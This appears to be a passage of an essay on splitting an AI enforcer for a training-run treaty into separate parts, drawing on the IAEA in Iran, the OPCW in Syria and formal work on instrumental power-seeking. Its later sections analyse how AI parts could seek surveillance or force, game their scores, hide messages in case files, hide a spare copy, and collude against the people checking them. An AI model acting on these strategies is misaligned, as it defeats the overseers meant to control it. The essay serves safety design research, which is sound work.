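On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. It said Iran had failed for years to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared locations. The Board has no power to authorise force, and it had not yet referred the new finding to the Security Council. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. Israel described its attack, which the Council had not approved, as self-defence against an imminent threat. The Board's finding was a verdict of a kind, but the states that used force did not rely on it and went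 far beyond anything it allowed.

The attack also ended most of the detection. Shortly before the war, Iran had told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors had never seen, and they were due to visit on the day the strikes began. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. It has also been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, though its guidelines call for a monthly check. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has estimated that the stockpile would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, but added that this does not mean Iran has one.

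UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 through an unusual procedure. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal allowed any participant in the deal to complain of a serious breach. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August, and the vote failed. Russia and China refused to recognise the renewed sanctions.

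This procedure works like an expiring chip licence. Normally a permanent member of the Council (China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States) can veto sanctions. Here the sanctions would return unless the Council voted otherwise, so a veto could only help to bring them back. Drafters can therefore prevent a blocked adjudicator from protecting an offender if they agree on the default beforehand. But the procedure could not make Russia and China apply the sanctions, and a lock likewise cannot make an enforcement agency carry out an order.

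The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Strikes in this war also hit nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In June the United States and Iran signed a preliminary deal to end the war. Grossi said that Iran's pledge not to build a nuclear weapon would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). Two rounds of bombing had wrecked much of Iran's nuclear programme but had not revealed where the uranium was, so any lasting agreement would still need inspectors.

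IAEA inspections in Iran have not got far. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported in November that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the disruption confused the victim with the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV. In October Grossi had told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). He may well be right about the law, but a government that expects to be bombed has an obvious reason not to reveal where its uranium is.

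Iran has also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, the Associated Press reported, and has asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential. The operator of a suspected data centre would have the same concern, because floor plans and chip records that help an inspectorate clear an honest site would also help an air force destroy it. If operators believe that evidence passes freely from inspectors to a military that could attack them, they will have less reason to cooperate, whether or not they are cheating.

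### Syria and the chemical weapons investigators

The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Syria joined the convention in 2013 under pressure from Russia and the United States, to avert threatened air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The threat of force therefore helped start the inspections. Chlorine attacks continued, and an OPCW fact-finding mission concluded with high confidence that the gas had been used as a weapon in three villages in 2014, but it had no mandate to identify the attackers.

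In August 2015 the Security Council voted unanimously to fill this gap by creating a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible (United Nations, *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2235 (2015)*, 2015). Its investigators could demand access to any place, person or material in Syria that they had reasonable grounds to examine. Russia, Syria's ally, voted in favour, and its ambassador agreed that the question of who had used the weapons remained unanswered.

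The investigators found against both sides in the war. The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) lists their main findings. They held Syria's armed forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, the Syrian state responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the Islamic State group responsible for two attacks. The Council responded more weakly than its original vote had suggested it would. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over the findings on the 2014 and 2015 attacks.

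Russia then blocked the investigation itself. The mechanism's mandate was due to expire in November 2017, and on 24 October, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed an extension. Sanders-Zakre (2017), in *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*, notes that Russia left open the possibility of reconsidering, depending on the results. The report blamed the Syrian government. On 16 November Russia vetoed another extension, which had 11 of 15 votes, and the next day it vetoed a Japanese proposal for 30 more days, so the mechanism closed. Russia said it objected because the investigators' methods needed substantial reform. Its own draft for an extension had won only four votes.

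Whether or not that objection was sound, the body that was supposed to act on the evidence also controlled whether anyone could collect it. A member of that body could see a finding before deciding whether the investigators should continue. The fact-finding mission continued, and in June 2018 it reported that chlorine and sarin had very likely been used at Ltamenah the year before. But Arms Control Today's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (2018) says that since the mechanism ended, nobody had attributed any confirmed attack to a perpetrator. The OPCW's head called this a "major gap".

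This is a reason for the training-run treaty to give the inspectorate a fixed term and budget that neither the court nor the signatories can cancel during a case. A government that cannot corrupt an inspector may find it just as useful to let the inspector's contract expire.

States that wanted the attackers named eventually bypassed the Security Council by turning to the OPCW, whose member states can take decisions by a two-thirds majority, without any country having a veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's staff identify perpetrators in Syria, as Oman Observer's *OPCW can now identify users of toxic arms* (2018) reported. Russia, Iran and Syria were among those opposed. The new Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later. According to its fifth report, published by the OPCW (2026), the team is not a judicial body. It establishes facts on a standard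 of "reasonable grounds" and leaves findings of non-compliance to the member states.

Those states did act on the team's first report, though mildly. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to tell Syria to put matters right, according to Rappler. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights, which they had never done to any country. The suspension did not open Syria's sites. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government gave the team full access for the first time. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that dozens of previously undeclared chemical bombs and rockets had been found, Newsday reported. Two months later the Executive Council restored Syria's vote by consensus (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*).

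Some states had used force in the meantime. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, more than six months before the investigators reported on it. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France struck Syria a week after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma. The OPCW's team did not attribute that attack to the Syrian air force until January 2023. In both cases the investigators eventually agreed with the states that had fired the missiles. These cases are awkward for anyone who wants coercion to wait for a verdict, since after Douma that would have meant waiting almost five years.

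Division did give the accused some protection. In November 2017 Syria reported that Islamic State had used toxic chemicals against another armed group. The inspectors found "no reasonable grounds" to conclude this, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW* report on the case. Syria was at war with Islamic State and had good reason to believe the accusation, or at least to make it. A separate body with no stake in the war could reject it, even though the accused was one of the most hated organisations in the world. The benefit was probably small, since Syria and its allies were bombing Islamic State anyway. It would matter more in the treaty example, where a separate finding could keep wrongly flagged data centres running if the enforcement agency actually had to wait for it.

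The protection also covered the guilty. Russia's vetoes shielded Syria from sanctions and from further investigations by the mechanism because both required the Security Council's approval. A rule that makes it hard to punish innocent data centre operators will usually also make it harder to punish those that cheat.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Madison's remedy depends on officials who want to keep their powers, a motive that designers of narrow AI systems are trying to avoid. An adjudicating AI without that motive might not resist if the enforcement agency took over its work, and the separation would then exist only on paper. Designers could train it to value the court's authority, but this would again create instrumental pressure, in the part of the enforcer that was meant to have neither force nor will. The AI would then have a reason to seek ways of defending that authority,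 including information about the agency and some means of stopping it.

Ambition is a more promising check in the human institutions that run the systems. A judge whose rulings the agency ignores loses standing and may complain publicly. An inspector can build a career on finding what others missed. These motives would survive in a divided AI enforcement system only if people still understood the cases well enough to notice when one institution encroached on another. Human judges who sign whatever the adjudicating AI drafts may lose the knowledge they need to check the other institutions, even if they keep their positions.

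Human institutions can also consult people who think independently, as the OPCW's Syria investigators took care to do. For its fifth report, the team approached four laboratories, a forensic institute and an independent chemist, consulted two toxicologists, and obtained weather assessments from separate sources. It chose specialists from different countries and institutions who had not worked on the incident before. Four copies of one AI model would not provide four independent opinions, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

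Three copies of one AI model might therefore fail because they agree too readily, whereas the Security Council failed over Syria because its members disagreed and any permanent member could block action. The Iranian and Syrian cases do not show how a division of powers performs when its parts think alike, so success among human institutions would be weak evidence for a design that uses copies.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) applies constitutional ideas to AI more generally. It treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor alongside people, states and businesses, and proposes checks among all four. It limits the argument to liberal democracies with market economies, because checks and balances presuppose a system of government that can distribute power. A treaty between rival states has no such system behind it. The Security Council can tell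 member states to apply sanctions, but nobody has the authority over the United States or Russia that a national government has over a local police force.

The comparison may be too pessimistic about AI in one respect, because engineers could build an AI coercion system that could act only through a locked breaker, whereas the states that bombed Iran already had air forces that no treaty body could have locked. But the breaker would restrain only that system. The signatories would keep their own armies, and any of them could still attack the suspected data centre before the court had ruled.

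## Whether narrow parts still have reasons to seek power

At the suspected data centre, the unitary enforcer had reason to gain more cameras, more force and protection from suspension, because each would help it stop illegal training runs from finishing. The main argument for splitting it up is that this instrumental pressure depends on a combination that no single part would have:

1. A system is under instrumental pressure only if it has a goal about the state of the world, can plan towards that goal and has the means to act on its plans.
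2. Each part of a split enforcer lacks at least one of these. The detection system cannot act, the adjudicator has no goal beyond ruling correctly on the file in front of it, and the coercion system follows orders without making plans.
3. Therefore no part of a split enforcer is under instrumental pressure.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. People who disagree about the dangers of AI mostly accept that the pressure to seek power requires a goal and some planning. Drexler points out in *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026) that many discussions drop Bostrom's condition that a system must act on final goals, and apply his thesis to anything intelligent. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which makes the case for the danger, similarly limits its central hypothesis to strategic and intelligent agents that make suitable kinds of plans.

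The premise that a system needs means to act is harder to defend. Closing one route leaves the system with a reason to find another, as in Omohundro's example of a system forbidden to edit its own code. A detection system that controls no cameras can ask for some, and if the inspectorate usually agrees, asking works almost as well as installing them. The premise is easier to defend if it requires only one available action that would leave the system better placed to reach its goal. Nearly any system whose output people read has such an action. Taking away a system's means is still a useful safeguard, but it only limits the pressure to seek power.

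### What the mathematics supports

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to make the general claim precise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They modelled an agent in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of choices made in steps. The world has a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. In each state the agent picks an action, which moves it to another state with a known probability. A discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy is a rule for picking actions that earns the highest possible total reward after discounting.

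Nobody knows what reward function a future AI will have, so Turner and colleagues looked for results that hold for most reward functions. They took a reward function and shuffled the rewards it assigns among the states in every possible way. They say an action "tends to be optimal" if at least as many shuffles favour it as favour the alternative.

For example, suppose a system can switch itself off for good or go down a corridor to one of three rooms and stay there. If only the long-run average reward counts, the reward in the corridor doesn't matter. When rewards are shuffled among the states, each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best in three-quarters of the shuffles.

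Their main theorem generalises this to any agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. It applies when swapping the labels on some states turns one set of long-run outcomes into part of a larger set, and neither set shares states with any remaining outcome that could be worth choosing. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling its rewards among the states make it optimal to end up in the larger set as in the smaller. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so these agents tend to avoid it if they can reach at least two other states where they could stay.

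The theorem assumes a perfect policy in a finite world that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend to trained systems, which are rarely perfect, but they did not prove this. The theorem also covers only where an agent ends up, not how it gets there. Turner and colleagues describe one environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

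The result depends heavily on the time horizon. With a discount rate of zero, only the next state counts. The system with the three rooms would then compare the corridor with being off, and half of the shuffles would favour each. Turner and colleagues make the same observation about their own example. This is encouraging for a split enforcer, because a detection system that reads one file, returns one number and stops has no later states in which power could be useful. But the shuffling represents not knowing which score a system has, and the signatories choose the detection system's score themselves. If they choose one that rewards surveillance, it doesn't help that other scores would not.

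In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people with their aims, but few of them try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and probably fail. Some goals give an AI no reason to gather power at all. If its only aim is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources would delay the delivery.

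Gallow then worked out what an agent with random desires would choose. In a single decision between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the options are. With more options and normally distributed desires, it leans somewhat towards those that leave less to chance. Gallow also found biases towards preserving the agent's desires and towards choices that allow more choices later, but none towards survival, self-improvement or resources as such. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

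Tarsney (2025) defends more of the original idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He describes an agent's position by the lotteries it makes available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position widens the range of available lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will make some sacrifice or take some risk to reach it. Survival, information and general-purpose resources such as money can count as power in this sense.

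Most real choices, however, close off some options and open others. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of an agent whose goals are unknown. In a version of the proof with four outcomes, the agent can either rule out one outcome and have an equal chance of each of the other three, or raise the chance of one outcome to a half and leave the others at a sixth each. An agent that is content with any outcome except one should rule out the bad one, which guarantees success, whereas boosting a good outcome would succeed only five times in six. An agent that values just one outcome should boost it, which gives it a half chance of success instead of a third.

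An enforcer resembles the agent whose goal is easy to satisfy, because a ban on large training runs holds in nearly every possible future. The exceptions are futures in which somebody finishes such a run. The enforcer therefore has most reason to seek the power to prevent outcomes, which under the treaty means surveillance and the ability to disable chips.

Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis is most useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. It may be little help in predicting agents in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and has other drawbacks. This may be the best formal reason for splitting an enforcer. A unitary enforcer that can inspect any site, rule on it and defeat the host's army is already close to absolute power over its subject, whereas a detection system that gains one more camera is still far from it. Splitting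 could therefore weaken each part's reasons to seek power, even if some remain.

Two other works question how strong the pressure to seek power would be. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that showing power would be useful to an agent is much easier than showing the agent will seek it, because agents have several goals and may not sacrifice the rest for one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors because they may also care somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere.

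Neither point helps much with narrow systems, which designers limit in task, inputs, permitted actions and duration. If the signatories give a detection system a single number to improve, it has no other goals to sacrifice. Narrowing a system's task can remove considerations that would have restrained it, even though it also limits what the system can do.

### Scoring each part by results

Whether each part lacks a goal about the world depends largely on how its designers score it. Scoring by results gives all three parts such a goal, yet it is the obvious choice because the signatories care about results.

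Suppose the inspectorate scores its detection system on the number of illegal runs it misses worldwide each year. The system cannot operate a circuit breaker, but if it can plan over several months, it has the same reason as the unitary enforcer to ask for more surveillance. It also has reason to make each site look as suspicious as possible, because the inspectorate is more likely to grant the request if the file is alarming.

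The court might score its adjudicator on how often senior judges reverse its rulings. But a ruling can survive review either because it is correct or because the judges cannot see what is wrong with it. The adjudicator could therefore improve its score by controlling which evidence goes into the file, and it would also benefit from short deadlines and narrow grounds for appeal. If only operators can appeal, it could eliminate reversals by acquitting everyone, which would end enforcement. A badly chosen measure can make a system useless rather than power-seeking, and the court could not detect this from the reversal figures alone.

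The enforcement agency might score its coercion system on the share of orders it completes. If an order to stop a site for 72 hours counts as failed whenever the site's generators start up, the system would score higher if it controlled fuel deliveries, had a hidden switch in each generator and had more machines at the gate. If the agency counts completed orders instead, the system would also score higher when the court issues more orders, especially easy ones. A lock on the breaker would still stop the system from opening it without an order, but not from requesting equipment in the meantime.

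Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) draws a distinction that suggests a remedy. Optimising an adviser for results favours manipulating the client's decisions, but optimising it for results given each action the client might take need not. Under the treaty, planning software could estimate what would happen if the agency cut the power or waited. The agency would check only the estimate for the action it took, so the software would not be rewarded for getting the run stopped or for keeping it going. It might still gain by steering the agency towards whichever action was easier to predict.

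The same approach works for the other parts. The agency could score the coercion system on whether it opened the named breaker on time, closed it after 72 hours and did nothing else. The system would have done its job even if the generators kept the site running. The court could test the adjudicator on a fixed set of old cases for which a panel had already agreed on the correct outcomes, and leave its live rulings out of the score. The adjudicator would then gain nothing from controlling appeals.

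### An extra data feed

Detection is the hardest function to score well, because more information usually helps to find violations. Suppose the detection system has electricity readings from all 1,000 data centres. It catches eight of the ten centres that are cheating and wrongly flags 50 honest ones. It can also ask for a record of the traffic on every centre's network cables. Assume that this record costs nothing and shows whether each centre is cheating.

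If the inspectorate scores the system on yearly misses, the feed is worth two misses, because the system would catch all ten cheats.

The problem remains if each case is scored separately on accuracy, though that seems narrower. Suppose the system reports a probability that each flagged centre is cheating, and the penalty is the square of the difference between that probability and the truth, which is 1 for a cheat and 0 for an honest centre. From the meters alone, the best estimate is 8 in 58, or about 14 per cent. The penalty is then about 0.74 when the centre is cheating and 0.02 when it is honest, for an average of 0.12. The feed would reduce the average to zero. This is an instance of Good's theorem, which Tarsney cites in connection with power. Free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.

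To make the feed worthless to the system, the inspectorate has to score how well the system reads the evidence in the file. One way is to take the system's penalty and subtract the penalty a careful reference reader would have received on the same file. With the meters alone, the system and the reference reader both report 14 per cent, so the difference between their penalties is zero. With the feed, both report the truth, and the difference is still zero.

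| Scoring rule | Meters only | With the feed | Value of the feed to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal runs missed in a year | 2 | 0 | 2 fewer misses |
| Average penalty for each flagged centre | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Penalty beyond that of a reference reader | 0 | 0 | None |

This works perfectly only for a system that reads every file as well as the reference reader does. A system that was poor at interpreting cable traffic would gain by keeping those records out of its files, so the inspectorate should not let it choose any of its evidence. But the feed would still expose two more cheats, and human inspectors would have to decide whether catching them justifies monitoring the traffic of 990 honest centres. The inspectors would then be the ones with a reason to seek more surveillance, and the signatories could at least ask them to justify their requests.

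Training a system on a score also does not necessarily make that score its goal. Drexler argues in *The Resource Frame* that rewards in training are adjustments to a system's internal settings, and that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often. A detection system that learned from a yearly count of misses might never plan for next year's count. But he accepts that systems can learn self-preserving and power-seeking behaviour from human writing, or through some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. A well-designed score therefore removes one source of pressure to seek power, but designers would still have to test for others.

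### Retraining the three parts together

Even if each part has a harmless score, the process that updates the parts may use one that isn't harmless. Suppose the treaty's secretariat reviews the whole enforcer every three months and replaces any part if a different version would let fewer illegal runs finish.

Suppose a secretariat is choosing between two detection systems. Version A includes innocent explanations in its files, and the court shuts down six of the ten cheating centres and five honest ones. Version B leaves the innocent explanations out, and the court shuts down eight cheating centres and 30 honest ones. If the secretariat counts only finished illegal runs, it will choose version B, because two finish under B and four under A. Version B need not have any goal of its own, and may have come to leave out the explanations by accident.

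At the next review, the secretariat might prefer an adjudicator that asks fewer questions, and at a later one, a coercion system that is slow to restore the power. After a few years, the enforcer as a whole would see more, convict more readily and use more force, much as if a single agent had planned it.

The secretariat could also count wrongful shutdowns. If each counted as a tenth of a finished illegal run, version A would score 4.5 and version B 5, so the secretariat would keep version A. But it can penalise only the harms it measures. A version that read engineers' private messages without causing any wrongful shutdowns would still have the advantage.

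Drexler gives social media as a present-day example of harm from this kind of selection. Companies optimised their algorithms for engagement, and the results included addiction and polarisation, although the algorithms were not pursuing goals of their own. *Reframing Superintelligence* calls tendencies that can look like instrumental goals "tropisms", after the biological term for growth towards or away from a stimulus. Drexler denies that a system with tropisms is equivalent to an agent with a will, or that a group of rational agents must act like one agent with a single goal. But he lists the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study.

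Selection can only preserve behaviour that has already occurred. Before the signatories' first vote on suspending the enforcer, an enforcer shaped only by selection would have no tendency to hide a spare copy, because no earlier version had benefited from doing so. An enforcer that can plan might hide one in advance. But if such votes took place every year, selection could gradually favour versions whose reports happened to reassure the signatories.

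The secretariat might also hand the retraining to an AI system and tell it to reduce violations. That system would have a goal about the world, the ability to plan, and control of all three parts, so the signatories would have rebuilt the unitary enforcer.

A safer process would update each part only against its own test and keep the combined results out of automatic retraining, but this makes some faults harder to find. For example, the detection system might report a probability of 14 per cent and the adjudicator treat it as strong suspicion, although both had passed their own tests. Somebody has to look at the combined results to notice this. If people then rewrite the tests, they bring the goal back into the process, but they can ask why the number of violations fell before they approve the change.

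### Too weak or too dangerous

In a 2022 survey of plans for making AI safe, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that designers can build parts that are both capable and narrow, as the discussion so far has assumed. He imagined Drexler proposing to divide AI into separate services, none with long-term goals of its own, though he warned that his imagined versions of people might misrepresent the real ones. Soares replied that either the services would fail to capture "the heart of intelligence" and be irrelevant, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem.

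Soares expects that at some point a system's abilities will spread rapidly to many new areas, but the training that kept it on task will not carry over nearly as well. Being rated harmless during training would then give little assurance about the system's later goals. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that tenacious people and institutions drive humanity's largest scientific and engineering achievements, so a mind that could match those achievements would probably have some tenacity too.

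Drexler replied in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies* that the objection confuses his model of AI services with his separate argument that collusion is fragile, which does not assume that anyone limits the systems' intelligence. In another exchange, he answered the charge that such systems would be weak by saying they could excel at engineering design, strategic planning and adversarial testing within limits on time and resources. *The Resource Frame* takes the same view and limits a system's authority and resources but not its capability.

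Drexler's argument is a good answer to the claim that separate services must be weak, but it is less convincing about the danger of a single service. Limits on time and authority restrict what a capable system can do, but if it has acquired a goal that outlasts its task, it has a reason to get around them. The other parts would then have to catch it, so Drexler's position depends on them not colluding with it.

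Drexler also argues that his critics have the heavier burden of proof, because they must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he only has to show that some designs can avoid this. That is fair in a debate about what is possible, but the signatories to a treaty would need evidence that the particular systems they were installing were safe.

Soares's objection applies more to some functions than others. Opening a breaker for 72 hours takes hardly any intelligence, so the coercion system can be weak without being irrelevant. The adjudicator has to be better at reasoning, but it can work on one file at a time, and human judges can check its rulings as long as they still understand the evidence. Detection is more difficult because, if companies use advanced AI to hide their training runs, the detection system may have to predict where they will hide the next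 one and design tests to expose it. A system that does this well is likely to be good at planning in general.

Soares also expected undivided systems to become dangerous before people with narrow AI could do anything about it. A ban on large training runs is meant to prevent this, so the enforcer would have to be working before anyone finished such a system. This favours simple detection using electricity meters and chip licences, which the signatories could put in place early and would not have to trust with open-ended plans.

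### Which choices remove the pressure

The period over which the signatories score a system can matter as much as what they score. Suppose that requesting a new camera network takes up so much of the detection system's capacity that it immediately misses one violation, but the cameras then catch one extra violation every two months. Over one month, the request causes one miss and prevents half of one on average, so a system that counts only that month's misses has no reason to make it. Over a year, the request causes one miss and prevents six, so a system that counts the whole year's misses does have a reason to make it.

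Restarting the system every month would shorten its planning horizon only if each new copy started afresh. The system would still have a longer horizon if the copies passed notes to one another, or if a yearly review chose between versions based on twelve months of results.

| Design choice | Effect on the AI systems | Who or what still has a reason to seek more power |
|---|---|---|
| Score detection on yearly misses | Creates pressure for more sensors | The detection system |
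| Score detection on reading the supplied file | Removes the gain from more sensors | The inspectors who choose the evidence |
| Score adjudication on reversals | Creates pressure to control evidence and appeals | The adjudicator |
| Score adjudication on a fixed set of old cases | Removes the gain from controlling appeals | Whoever chooses the cases |
| Score coercion on completed orders | Creates pressure for more force | The coercion system |
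| Score coercion on keeping to the terms of the order | Removes the gain from more force | Officials who want the site closed |
| End each task with its case and keep no memory | Removes the later benefit of power | Whoever keeps records from case to case |
| Retrain all parts to reduce violations | Brings the pressure back for the whole enforcer | The retraining process |
| Update each part against its own test | Removes selection for combined power | The people who compare results and rewrite the tests |

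With the safer choices in place, the detection system would report a 14 per cent chance that the suspected data centre was cheating, and would gain nothing by asking for cameras. If the court issued an order, the coercion system would open the breaker for 72 hours. The generators would start, and the system would have no reason to do anything about them. Inspectors, judges and governments would have to decide whether to go further, and they may have their own reasons to expand their mandates. An illegal run might finish while they were deciding, because none of the AI systems would have a reason to prevent it by other means.

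## When the parts would collude

Suppose the signatories score all three parts by results. The detection system gains from more cameras, the adjudicator from having few rulings reversed, and the coercion system from completing many easy orders. Each could help the others. The detection system could write case files that leave a reviewing judge little to question. The adjudicator could support the detection system's requests for cameras, and order shutdowns mainly at sites that put up no resistance. The coercion system could report signs of cheating at every site it closed. Such help would be collusion, meaning coordination that works against the purpose of having the parts check one another.

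Safer scores would remove these reasons to collude. But a system can acquire goals that its score does not reward, so the signatories also need to know whether parts with bad goals would manage to work together.

### Drexler's six conditions

Drexler complains that many AI safety researchers assume that very capable systems will collude. He argues that people can get trustworthy answers from untrustworthy systems by having them check one another in conditions where colluding is a losing strategy. His 2019 report on the idea lists five conditions that make collusion easier, each with an opposite that makes it harder. His later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adds a sixth, free communication.

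| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | The three-part enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Unfavourable, with only three |
| Collusion survives a defector | One defector ruins it | Depends on what the colluders want |
| Similar actors | Different histories and opposed objectives | Depends on who builds and trains the parts |
| Free communication | A few narrow channels | Depends on the format of files and orders |
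| Repeated dealings with visible actions | Single decisions, with most actions hidden | Unfavourable, because the same parts meet in every case |
| Common knowledge of the situation | Ignorance of the facts that matter for strategy | Depends on what the parts learn in training |

The number of parts that must collude depends on the goal. Letting a cheating data centre go free takes no collusion, because any one part can do it alone. The detection system can leave the site out of its reports, the adjudicator can acquit it, or the coercion system can fail to cut its power. Shutting down an honest centre is harder, but it may take only two parts. If the detection system invents the evidence and the adjudicator signs the order, an honest coercion system will carry it out, because its job is to obey valid orders.

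Designers have considerable control over how the systems communicate. The detection system has to send the adjudicator a case file, and it could hide a message in the wording of a long file in free prose. A form with fixed fields would leave much less room for one. Drexler adds that systems without access to a shared clock would struggle to coordinate the timing of their actions. The signatories could also partly address the problem of repeated dealings by restarting each system for every case with no memory of the last one.

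Similarity between the systems is harder to remove. The signatories could penalise the detection system for missed violations and the adjudicator for wrongful convictions, but those aims would differ without being opposed, so both systems might still prefer that nobody ever voted to suspend the enforcer.

Common knowledge means that every part knows the situation, knows that the others know it, and so on. Drexler suggests training each system only on what its task requires. This would be difficult if the parts were language models, since the treaty would be public and their training data would probably include text about it. When a reader objected that language models all learn from much the same text, Drexler replied that this would remove one of the six obstacles for some tasks but leave the other five in place.

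Drexler claims only that some arrangements of capable systems would not collude, and his argument is about AI systems that answer questions. Detection and adjudication are close to this, since one system answers whether a site looks suspicious and the other whether the file proves a violation, but coercion is not. Drexler's agency architecture, with its competing proposers and critics, also has many more than three parts. An enforcer could copy this by having several detection systems read the same meters and criticise one another's files.

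### Two simple models

Under generous assumptions, adding parts makes collusion much less likely. Suppose each part is willing to collude with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and that any unwilling part will expose the rest and convince people. The chance that all three parts of the enforcer are willing is 0.8³, or 51 per cent. With twenty parts, it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent.

Independence between the parts matters a great deal. If they are copies of one model, they are probably all willing or all unwilling to collude, and the chance of collusion stays near 80 per cent however many there are. If there is even a 10 per cent chance that something all twenty parts share, such as their training data, gives them the same disposition, the chance of collusion rises from about 1 per cent to 9 per cent.

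The model also assumes that collusion must be unanimous. If any two of the three parts are enough, the chance of collusion rises to 90 per cent, which is higher than for a single part. If a majority of twenty is enough, it is over 99 per cent. A reader who disagreed with Drexler pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a larger circle can more easily gather enough support for a coup. Drexler answered that defectors make large human conspiracies harder. Both can be right, because a coup can succeed without everyone's support, but a secret is kept only if everyone who knows it stays quiet. Extra parts therefore help the signatories only if each one can see the misconduct and stop or report it.

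Repeated collusion needs a different model. Suppose a part gains 1 in every round it colludes. It can instead expose the others for a one-time reward of 10, but doing so ends the collusion for good. The part values each round at δ times the round before, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. Colluding forever is then worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). If δ is below 0.9, this is less than 10, and the part does better by exposing the others.

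This model assumes that the parts plan over many rounds, that exposure always succeeds, and that nobody can punish the part that reports. A part that ignores later rounds has a discount factor of zero and would report for any reward above 1.

The discount factor can also stand for the chance that the arrangement survives into another round. At 0.9 it lasts ten rounds on average, so a reward worth ten rounds of collusion only equals the value of colluding. If the signatories replaced one of the parts after a fifth of all rounds, chosen at random, the factor could not exceed 0.8. Colluding would then be worth at most 5, and a reward of 10 would be more than enough. If the parts expected to work together for 100 rounds, the signatories would have to offer more than 100.

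A known end date could deter collusion even more if only the first part to report receives the reward. In the last round, every part would rather report than collect a final gain of 1. Each would therefore want to report one round earlier, before the others, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so collusion would never begin. But this assumes that each part takes the others' choices as given when it makes its own, and very capable systems might not.

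### Cooperation without messages or repetition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued to Drexler in a public exchange that it was hubris to expect twenty systems, all much smarter than people, to work against one another when each would do better by cooperating. Each could simulate a range of systems that the others might be, and cooperate if enough of those would cooperate in return, so they would not need to meet or exchange promises. People could not join the bargain because they cannot predict such systems well enough to make their own cooperation depend on what the systems would do.

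Suppose the detection system and the adjudicator each know of the other's misconduct, and each can report it or stay silent. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) models collusion with payoffs that fit this case. If both stay silent, each gets 2, and if both report, each gets 0. If only one reports, it gets 3 and the silent one loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each system gets 1 more by reporting, whatever the other does, so the usual prediction is that both will report, which would be an excellent result for the signatories even though both systems would be better off staying silent.

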